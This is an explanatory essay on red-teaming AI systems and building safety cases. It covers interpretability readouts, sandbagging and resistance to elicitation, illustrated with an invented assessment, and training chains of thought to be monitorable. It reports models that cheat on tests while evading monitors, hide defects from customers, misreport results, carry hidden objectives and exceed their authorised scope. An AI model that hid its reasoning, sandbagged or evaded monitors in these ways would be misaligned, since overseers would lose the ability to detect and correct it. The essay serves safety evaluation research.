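*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ruled out text inversion by giving the same text to three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The NLA's descriptions differed between versions, which the shared text can't explain. Across twelve versions of four base models, the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

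Red teams often fine-tune the model they are testing, and training a new verbalizer for each copy would be expensive. In the same experiment, the verbalizers were trained only on the original models and still worked to some extent on the altered ones. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbalizer the difference between an altered model's activations and the original's, and recovered the hidden word for most of the models they tried. But a single word is much simpler than a strategy, and the researchers knew there was a secret to find.

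### From an idea to a plan

If a reading contains the words "grader" and "mislead", they may reflect a plan to mislead the grader, a warning in the prompt, or a mistake the model has just detected. To tell which, researchers need to change the idea inside the model and see what else changes.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, offers a way to do this. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, links internal states to words the model is disposed to say. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change in the internal vector h affects the vector at the last layer, for the current token and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

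J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output at some point, though not necessarily next.

The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the internal state that a few such words can describe. They compare it to the "global workspace" in a neuroscientific theory, which holds that the brain broadcasts a small amount of information to many separate processes. In the layers where it was active, the J-space held around 25 word-like elements at once and never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

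In one experiment, the model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, which shows that the model was using the unstated idea. In 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the new idea 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

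Other experiments found that an idea could be present without affecting the model's output on some tasks. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in each task, so its presence alone didn't show whether the model was relying on it.

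An idea may also be present because someone mentioned it. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that merely mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling a model to ignore something also made it appear more often than not mentioning it. This is a serious problem for control evaluations, whose prompts are full of references to monitors, rules and forbidden actions. A harmless model would probably represent these too, so a red team needs to compare its readings with those from a model that has read the same prompt and isn't attacking.

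The point at which a description mentions deception can also help show whether the model planned it. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A second method, which traces how internal features affect an answer, supported this conclusion by showing that the model relied on an answer it had worked out before using the calculator.

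A plan should exist before the action and shape the steps that lead to it. The clearest example comes from poetry. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model was preparing to rhyme with "fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed to fit, which is hard to explain unless the model had chosen the rhyme first.

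Researchers can make similar changes by editing an NLA description and using the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's internal state. In one test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model much more likely to give an odd number. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it seems to have changed how the model represented the situation. But the original behaviour was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. In a separate rhyming experiment, such edits worked only about half the time.

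As with weight noising, any edit to a model's internals can change its behaviour just by disrupting the model, so evaluators need to compare each edit's effect with that of a random edit of the same size.

### What no description can reach

These tools may be unable to put some of what a model uses into words. The Jacobian lens has the narrowest vocabulary because it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. For example, it shows "prompt injection", the practice of hiding instructions in material that a model reads, as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the idea by comparing an internal state with whole candidate phrases, but this still works only if one of the phrases fits the state.

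A list of words also leaves out how they relate to each other. A reader can easily connect "spider", "legs" and "eight", but a strategy consists largely of the order of its steps and the conditions for taking them. An NLA can describe these relations in sentences, but such specific claims are also the ones it is most likely to fabricate.

Habitual behaviour may not appear in the lens at all. *Verbalizable Representations* describes a test in which a model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length. The model broke its lines at about the right column, yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the components for numbers made no difference. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer. The model could therefore use the line length without representing it in a readable form. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently practised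 harmful behaviour might likewise bypass the J-space.

The line-length result suggests a partial remedy. A question can bring hidden information into readable form, so a red team could ask the model about its own behaviour and take readings while it answers, whether or not the answer is honest. But the red team would have to know roughly what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can't put some of its information into words. Their example is an implanted trigger that other techniques can detect but the model can't describe.

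An auditor can miss even an idea with a clear name by reading the wrong layer. In an audit of a model with an implanted hidden objective, an NLA trained just before the middle layer picked up references to that objective, but NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model did not. Finding no strategy is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

### Models that reason in loops or vectors

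The main experiments on all three tools used models that do their long reasoning in words, so the results may not carry over to other designs. In a looped model, a state after one loop may mean something different from a state after four. The Jacobian lens would probably need a separate calculation for each loop, and a verbalizer trained on one loop might misread states from the others.

NLAs are harder to use on models that reason in neuralese. An NLA's supervised stage depends on summaries of text the model has just read, but a long series of hidden steps has no text to summarise. Researchers could train the verbalizer on activations from ordinary reading and apply it to the hidden steps, but its descriptions might then be fluent and wrong, with no surrounding text to check them against.

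*Verbalizable Representations* speculates that models keep their working ideas close to words because words are their only means of acting. If that is right, a model that passes vectors to itself for hundreds of steps has less need to keep them close to words. Engels and colleagues could translate most of what DiffusionGemma passes between rounds, but DiffusionGemma builds those vectors from word vectors by design.

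Evaluators can at least test a tool on problems with known intermediate steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49, in that order, at later and later layers. A red team could give a looped or latent-reasoning model similar problems, check whether the tool finds the right values in the right order, and replace one value to see whether the answer changes. A tool that fails on arithmetic should not be trusted with anything harder, though passing would not prove that it can read a strategy.

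### Treating a reading as a suggestion

A red team can use a reading without first proving that it is true. Suppose that in the invented example, where the red team's best strategy succeeds 10% of the time, the readings repeatedly describe an approach that nobody on the team had considered. The team can write the approach up as a plan, have the model carry it out and count the successes. If it succeeds 25% of the time, r rises to 25%, even if the reading was false and the model had never thought of the approach. If it fails, the team has lost only the effort of running the trials.

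Anthropic's researchers used NLAs in much this way when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. For one prompt, the NLA's descriptions kept referring to a Russian speaker well before the model began to write in Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The researchers used the NLA only to decide where to look, and their finding rests on the training data.

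Results were more mixed in the audit of the model with the hidden objective. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that added odd details to its answers, such as chocolate in recipes, because it believed that automated graders preferred them. AI agents with an NLA identified this reason more often than agents without one, and could do so without seeing the training data. But they didn't find significantly more of the odd behaviours. The NLA helped more with explaining behaviour the agents had already noticed than with finding new behaviour, and a red team looking for unknown strategies needs the latter more.

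Reading the activation at every token also becomes impractical once a transcript exceeds about 10,000 tokens, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. A red team would have to concentrate on likely decision points, such as the moments before the model issues a command, and pursue only themes that recur over several neighbouring tokens.

Picking the best of many suggestions inflates the score, just as picking the best filler does. Suppose a red team tests 20 suggestions in 50 trials each, and every suggestion has a true success rate of 10%. The best of the 20 will typically score about 18% by luck, which is above the 15% that the developer in the example would accept. The red team should therefore run the best suggestion again on new trials and report that result.

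## Deciding what the red team's result can support

Developers use a red team's score in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic says a safety case should be clear and checkable, and should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

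A score can support a full bound, a limited bound or no bound. A full bound caps the model's success rate on every kind of task it will do in deployment. A limited bound covers only the tasks on which there is good evidence that the red team did at least as well as the model could. Without such evidence, the score shows only that harm can get past the safeguards at least that often.

### An invented assessment

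Suppose a developer wants to deploy a new model that does much of its reasoning in internal states. The developer will accept a success rate of up to 30% for a hostile model, because other safeguards back up the ones being tested. The red team runs 2,000 trials at each stage, half on short tasks of up to ten actions and half on long tasks of fifty or more. It also puts an older model through the same training. This comparison model is about as good at ordinary work, but it writes out its reasoning, and the red team has found no sign that it holds back.

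| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, with prompts and tools | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| New model, after SFT | 19% | 17% | 18% |
| New model, after RL | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| Comparison model, after SFT | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Comparison model, after RL | 22% | 38% | 30% |

The new model's 19% score may not be its limit. With 2,000 trials, the margin of error is about two points either way, which puts the score well below 30% but doesn't show whether the model could do better. The new model barely improved under RL, although the same RL run took the comparison model from 17% to 30% and so was capable of producing a large improvement.

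Almost all of the gap comes from the long tasks. On short tasks, the two models finish two points apart, which could be chance. Human experts who attempt the short tasks themselves succeed 21% of the time. Since both models and the experts perform at about the same level, the safeguards are probably what limits them.

On long tasks, the new model may have reached a true ceiling, it may be resisting, or the training set-up may not suit it. The comparison model's success doesn't rule out a poor set-up, because settings that work for one model can fail for another. Two checks help to separate the explanations:

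| Explanation | Same RL on a harmless long task | Training on a few successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| True ceiling | The model improves, unless it is weak at all long tasks | Little change, or a slow rise as the examples increase |
| Resistance | The model improves | A fast rise, larger than the examples could teach |
| Poor set-up | Little or no improvement | The score may rise, but more RL adds nothing |

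The red team starts with a harmless task that has the same length, tools and kind of score as the attack tasks. The new model improves from 17% to 37% and the comparison model from 16% to 36%, so the set-up works for both. The red team also tries four other RL settings on the attack tasks, and none gets the new model above 19%. Together, these results make it unlikely that a poor set-up explains the new model's low scores on the attack tasks.

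RL achieved so little because it had nothing to reinforce on most of the long tasks. The new model succeeds often on a few of them and never on most of the others. In the training logs, 70% of groups of eight attempts at these tasks contain only failures, compared with the roughly 23% (0.83⁸) expected if the model had a 17% chance of success on every task. On the harmless task, only 29% of groups fail completely. This pattern fits resistance, but it also fits a model that can't do most of the long attack tasks.

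The second check can separate those two. The red team takes 20 of the comparison model's successful attempts, keeps only the actions, and trains the new model on them. This raises the new model's success rate on long tasks it hasn't seen from 18% to 33%. Training the pre-RL version of the comparison model on the same 20 examples raises its rate only from 16% to 20%. Another RL run then raises the new model's rate to 41%.

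So 18% understated the model's ability. Resistance is the best remaining explanation, although a habit left over from earlier training could have the same effect, and the new model may also learn faster from examples. The developer doesn't need to settle which explanation is right, because 41% is already above its limit. It also can't treat 41% as the model's maximum, because nobody knows whether the second course of training drew out all the ability that the first full course missed.

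That discovery also weakens the result for short tasks, since the model may be holding back there too. The red team repeats the second check on short tasks, and the score rises only from 20% to 21%. Allowing for chance brings the figure to about 24%. The developer then adds five points, because later work never raised a score by more than that in its past assessments, and the total of 29% is just under the limit.

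A fair statement of the final claim would be:

> On tasks of up to ten actions, with the tested safeguards, tools and model settings, a hostile version of this model would succeed in at most 29% of attempts. The red team's best strategy succeeded in 21%, and the other 8 percentage points allow for chance and ordinary shortfalls in elicitation. This assumes the model has no method far better than those the human experts and the comparison model used. On longer tasks, the model can succeed in at least about 40% of attempts, and the evidence supports no upper limit.

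Reporting that "the model succeeds in 19% of attempts" would have been accurate for the first run but badly misleading. Different results from the checks would have supported different claims. If the success rate on the long tasks had also stayed at 19% after training on successful attempts, the developer could have argued for a full bound, subject to the same assumption. If nobody had been able to produce a successful attempt to train on, the red team couldn't have told whether the model had reached the limit of its ability or was resisting elicitation. The developer then couldn't have claimed any bound for the long tasks, even if the model had scored 18% on them.

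### Why the assumption may hold anyway

The assessment had a comparison model that could do the task, but many red teams won't have one. Without such direct evidence, they can still argue that they can match the model being evaluated.

Models may be poor at eliciting their own abilities, since they get no practice runs. Greenblatt adds that if models become good at this, their abilities should also become easier for others to elicit, with a few examples producing large gains. In that case r would rise along with m. But he makes this prediction for models with architectures similar to those of early 2024. If a model reasons in internal vectors, the red team may have no good examples of reasoning to give it. The argument also fails when the model needs no elicitation, as with the unreported software flaw described earlier.

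The red team can also count outcomes without reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI could count GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks even when they contained no written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that AISI found Astra went outside its assigned task and completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

When AISI told Astra that anything not explicitly listed was out of scope, the rate fell substantially. An outcome score therefore measures what a model did under particular instructions, which may be far less than it could do. It also requires a visible outcome, and a subtle flaw in a research project that causes trouble a year later may leave nothing to count during the test.

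Greenblatt also argues that a red team doesn't have to find every strategy. Suppose there are N strategies that seem equally good in advance, and the red team finds all but one and confirms that the safeguards stop them. If the safeguards are general, and not tuned to those particular strategies, they will very likely stop the last one too. If they aren't, the model still doesn't know which strategy would work. The chance of catching a model that picks one at random is:

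(N − 1) / N

With 20 strategies, that is 95%. The red team therefore needs a large, representative sample of the best strategies, and missing one changes little.

This is a good argument when the missing strategy resembles the others or the model can't tell which is best. Suppose instead that 19 strategies each succeed 10% of the time and the missing one succeeds 60% of the time. A model choosing at random among all 20 would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the red team's 10% would be nearly right, but a model that could recognise the best strategy would succeed 60% of the time.

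The sample may also be unrepresentative in a way that more attempts can't fix. If 5% of good strategies were of some unusual kind, 50 strategies drawn at random would miss that kind about 8% of the time. But a human red team doesn't draw at random, and if its members never think of that kind of strategy, they will still miss it after 5,000 attempts.

Greenblatt put the chance of strategies this different from human ones at roughly 10–20% for the first AI systems useful enough to transform society, and thought there would probably be good warning signs. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* is more pessimistic about any plan that starts from a list of worrying scenarios, and warns that frontier AI may produce "not just the unexpected, but the unexpectable". The paper doesn't show that such a strategy exists for any particular set of safeguards, and Greenblatt's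 figure is a personal estimate from early in the debate, so a reviewer can't calculate much from either.

A reviewer can use two tests to check whether the red team has run out of human ideas, though neither can detect a strategy that no person would think of. In the first, two groups search separately and then compare lists. If one group finds 12 strategies, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together the groups have found 14, so few are probably missing. The second test compares the strategies' success rates. If the ten best strategies all succeed between 16% and 20% of the time, one more like them would change little. If the best succeeds 19% of the time and the next best 7%, the red team may have found its best strategy by luck and could easily have missed a better one.

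### Margins, withheld claims and limits on design

A developer that doubts its red team can add a safety margin to the score. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, by thezvi, argues that no testers can elicit everything that internet users will after a model's release, so developers should set their thresholds on the assumption that others will elicit more. The margin must also cover capability gains between tests. OpenAI planned to repeat its evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the draft of that policy.

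Margins take little work and are easy to explain, but they depend on past errors being a good guide to the next one. In the invented assessment, adding a five-point margin to the first long-task score would have given about 25%, after allowing for chance, and the developer would have deployed a model that could succeed 41% of the time. Covering that error would have required a 23-point margin, which would also have ruled out the short tasks. Margins therefore suit ordinary shortfalls, such as a prompt that could have been better, but they handle resistance poorly, as they do a design that lets the model reason unseen for much longer than its predecessors.

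Alternatively, the developer in the example could withhold the claim and restrict the model. It could allow only short tasks and end each session after ten actions. It would also have to stop the model from leaving notes for the next session, or the model could spread a long plan across many sessions. For long tasks, the developer would need an argument that doesn't use the red team's score. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* suggests showing that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and that monitoring would catch any dangerous plan that does need it. The developer would need a separate case for any route to harm that doesn't require readable reasoning.

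Withholding a claim is the most honest response to missing evidence, and probably the hardest to maintain under commercial pressure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies that set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are insufficient. Those conditions help here only if safeguards count as insufficient when the evidence for them is missing. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and for exceeding its authorised scope. Testers had seen that behaviour, whereas a developer with a low score and doubts about its red team has no such incident to cite.

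Developers can also avoid the problem by limiting opaque reasoning when they design the model. *A Concrete Roadmap* notes that they might decline to build architectures that are harder to make safe, either voluntarily or because governments require it. This helps with both sides of the inequality, but the developer must decide before training, and the choice may reduce performance. A limit on depth also doesn't stop models from getting better at reasoning without words as their base models improve.

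### Training a model to write informative reasoning

If a model still writes some reasoning, its developer can try to make that reasoning more useful to a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) observe that ordinary training shapes the chain of thought only to produce high-scoring answers, so nothing in that training preserves information that only a monitor would need. They add a training stage that rewards the model for writing a chain of thought that carries information about the output that follows it.

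For each prompt x, the model produces several attempts, each with a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward compares how likely the output is after its own chain of thought with how likely it is, on average, after all those sampled for the prompt:

reward = (1 / length of o) × [ ln p(o | x, z) − ln (average of p(o | x, zₖ)) ]

Suppose one of four attempts ends in a one-word answer. That answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.25), or about 1.16. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would give no information about which answer was coming.

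During training, Anwar and colleagues cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so the pressure falls on the least informative reasoning. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. Without that penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words private meanings. The training uses no labels for bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn about a particular monitor it could evade.

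The clearest results come from two models whose reasoning had become misleading. One was a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to cheat on programming tests while evading a monitor. The other was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that hid product defects from customers. It had learned to do this from some documents, and had learned from others that a monitor was watching its reasoning and that it might be shut down.

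| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programming: cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Programming: other solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support: defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support: denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

By these averages, the share of programming solutions with unnoticed cheating fell from about 85% to about 17%. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of other solutions.

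Anwar and colleagues also applied the new training to a version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to reason more briefly. On difficult science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in reasoning length. Monitorability had fallen only from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale, as scored by another AI model. On competition mathematics, the training recovered only 24% of the loss.

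The method also helped with a model whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. On three safety benchmarks, monitors and a simple classifier that read the model's internal states became better at predicting unsafe answers, with balanced accuracy rising by 3 to 11 percentage points. The evidence that the written reasoning had more influence on the final answer was weaker. The share of chains of thought with at least one influential passage rose in every comparison, but the margins of error overlapped, and on one benchmark the text became about twice as long.

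Other work suggests that the choice of method and data matters. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tried three methods, including RL that rewards a monitor's success. Scores generally improved, though the amount depended on the method, the model and the monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that ordinary RL can also make reasoning more informative, but only with suitable training data. However, *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* warns that training a model not to write problematic reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour.

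The method of Anwar and colleagues is less useful to a red team than one would expect from these numbers. It rewards reasoning that predicts what the model does, but a red team also needs to know which options the model rejected and whether it was trying. A model could plan internally, write an accurate summary of the action it had chosen and earn the full reward. If all of the model's reasoning is latent, there is no text to train.

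The training can also change the behaviour itself. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, where the model does the same thing and its reasoning now shows it, from replacement, where the model switches to different reasoning and different behaviour. On the programming tests, replacement accounted for most of the improvement. That is good for safety, but it means the retrained model may not show what the original would have done. A red team should treat the retrained model as a new model and measure it again. Those measurements apply only if the developer deploys that version.

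Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. They found no meaningful increase in the ability to do this on the science questions. They haven't tested stronger agents whose reasoning became misleading on its own, or whether the gains survive further training. For now, the method is a promising way to keep written reasoning useful, but it can't replace a test of what the model can do without written reasoning.

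### What OpenAI's safety cases ask for

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to assess as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

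The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main technical requests in OpenAI's guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought, and monitor agents live with a system that can pause a run. They should also keep records that nobody can alter and track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run.

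Neither account mentions requiring anyone to show that a red team drew out the model's best performance, though two of the requests come close. Tracking whether a model recognizes tests would help a reviewer interpret a low score. OpenAI also recommends attacking its own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, with versions of the models taken from frontier training runs. This gives the red team access to the model's own ideas. But if a model held back, the sandbox would look stronger than it was, so a reviewer would still need the checks for resistance.

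OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among its research categories, for which the company was still developing threat models and evaluations. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now uses safety cases, evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of containment.

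Outside assessors may come closer to answering the question. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in the same month, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research examine four claims. One is that "strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion", and another is that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The value of the first claim depends on how strong the red teaming is. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language report on a later OpenAI post, notes that the results of such audits depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and can publish the questions it couldn't assess. If Apollo finds no subversion, a reviewer should check whether its report shows that the same methods can bring out subversion in a model known to be capable of it.
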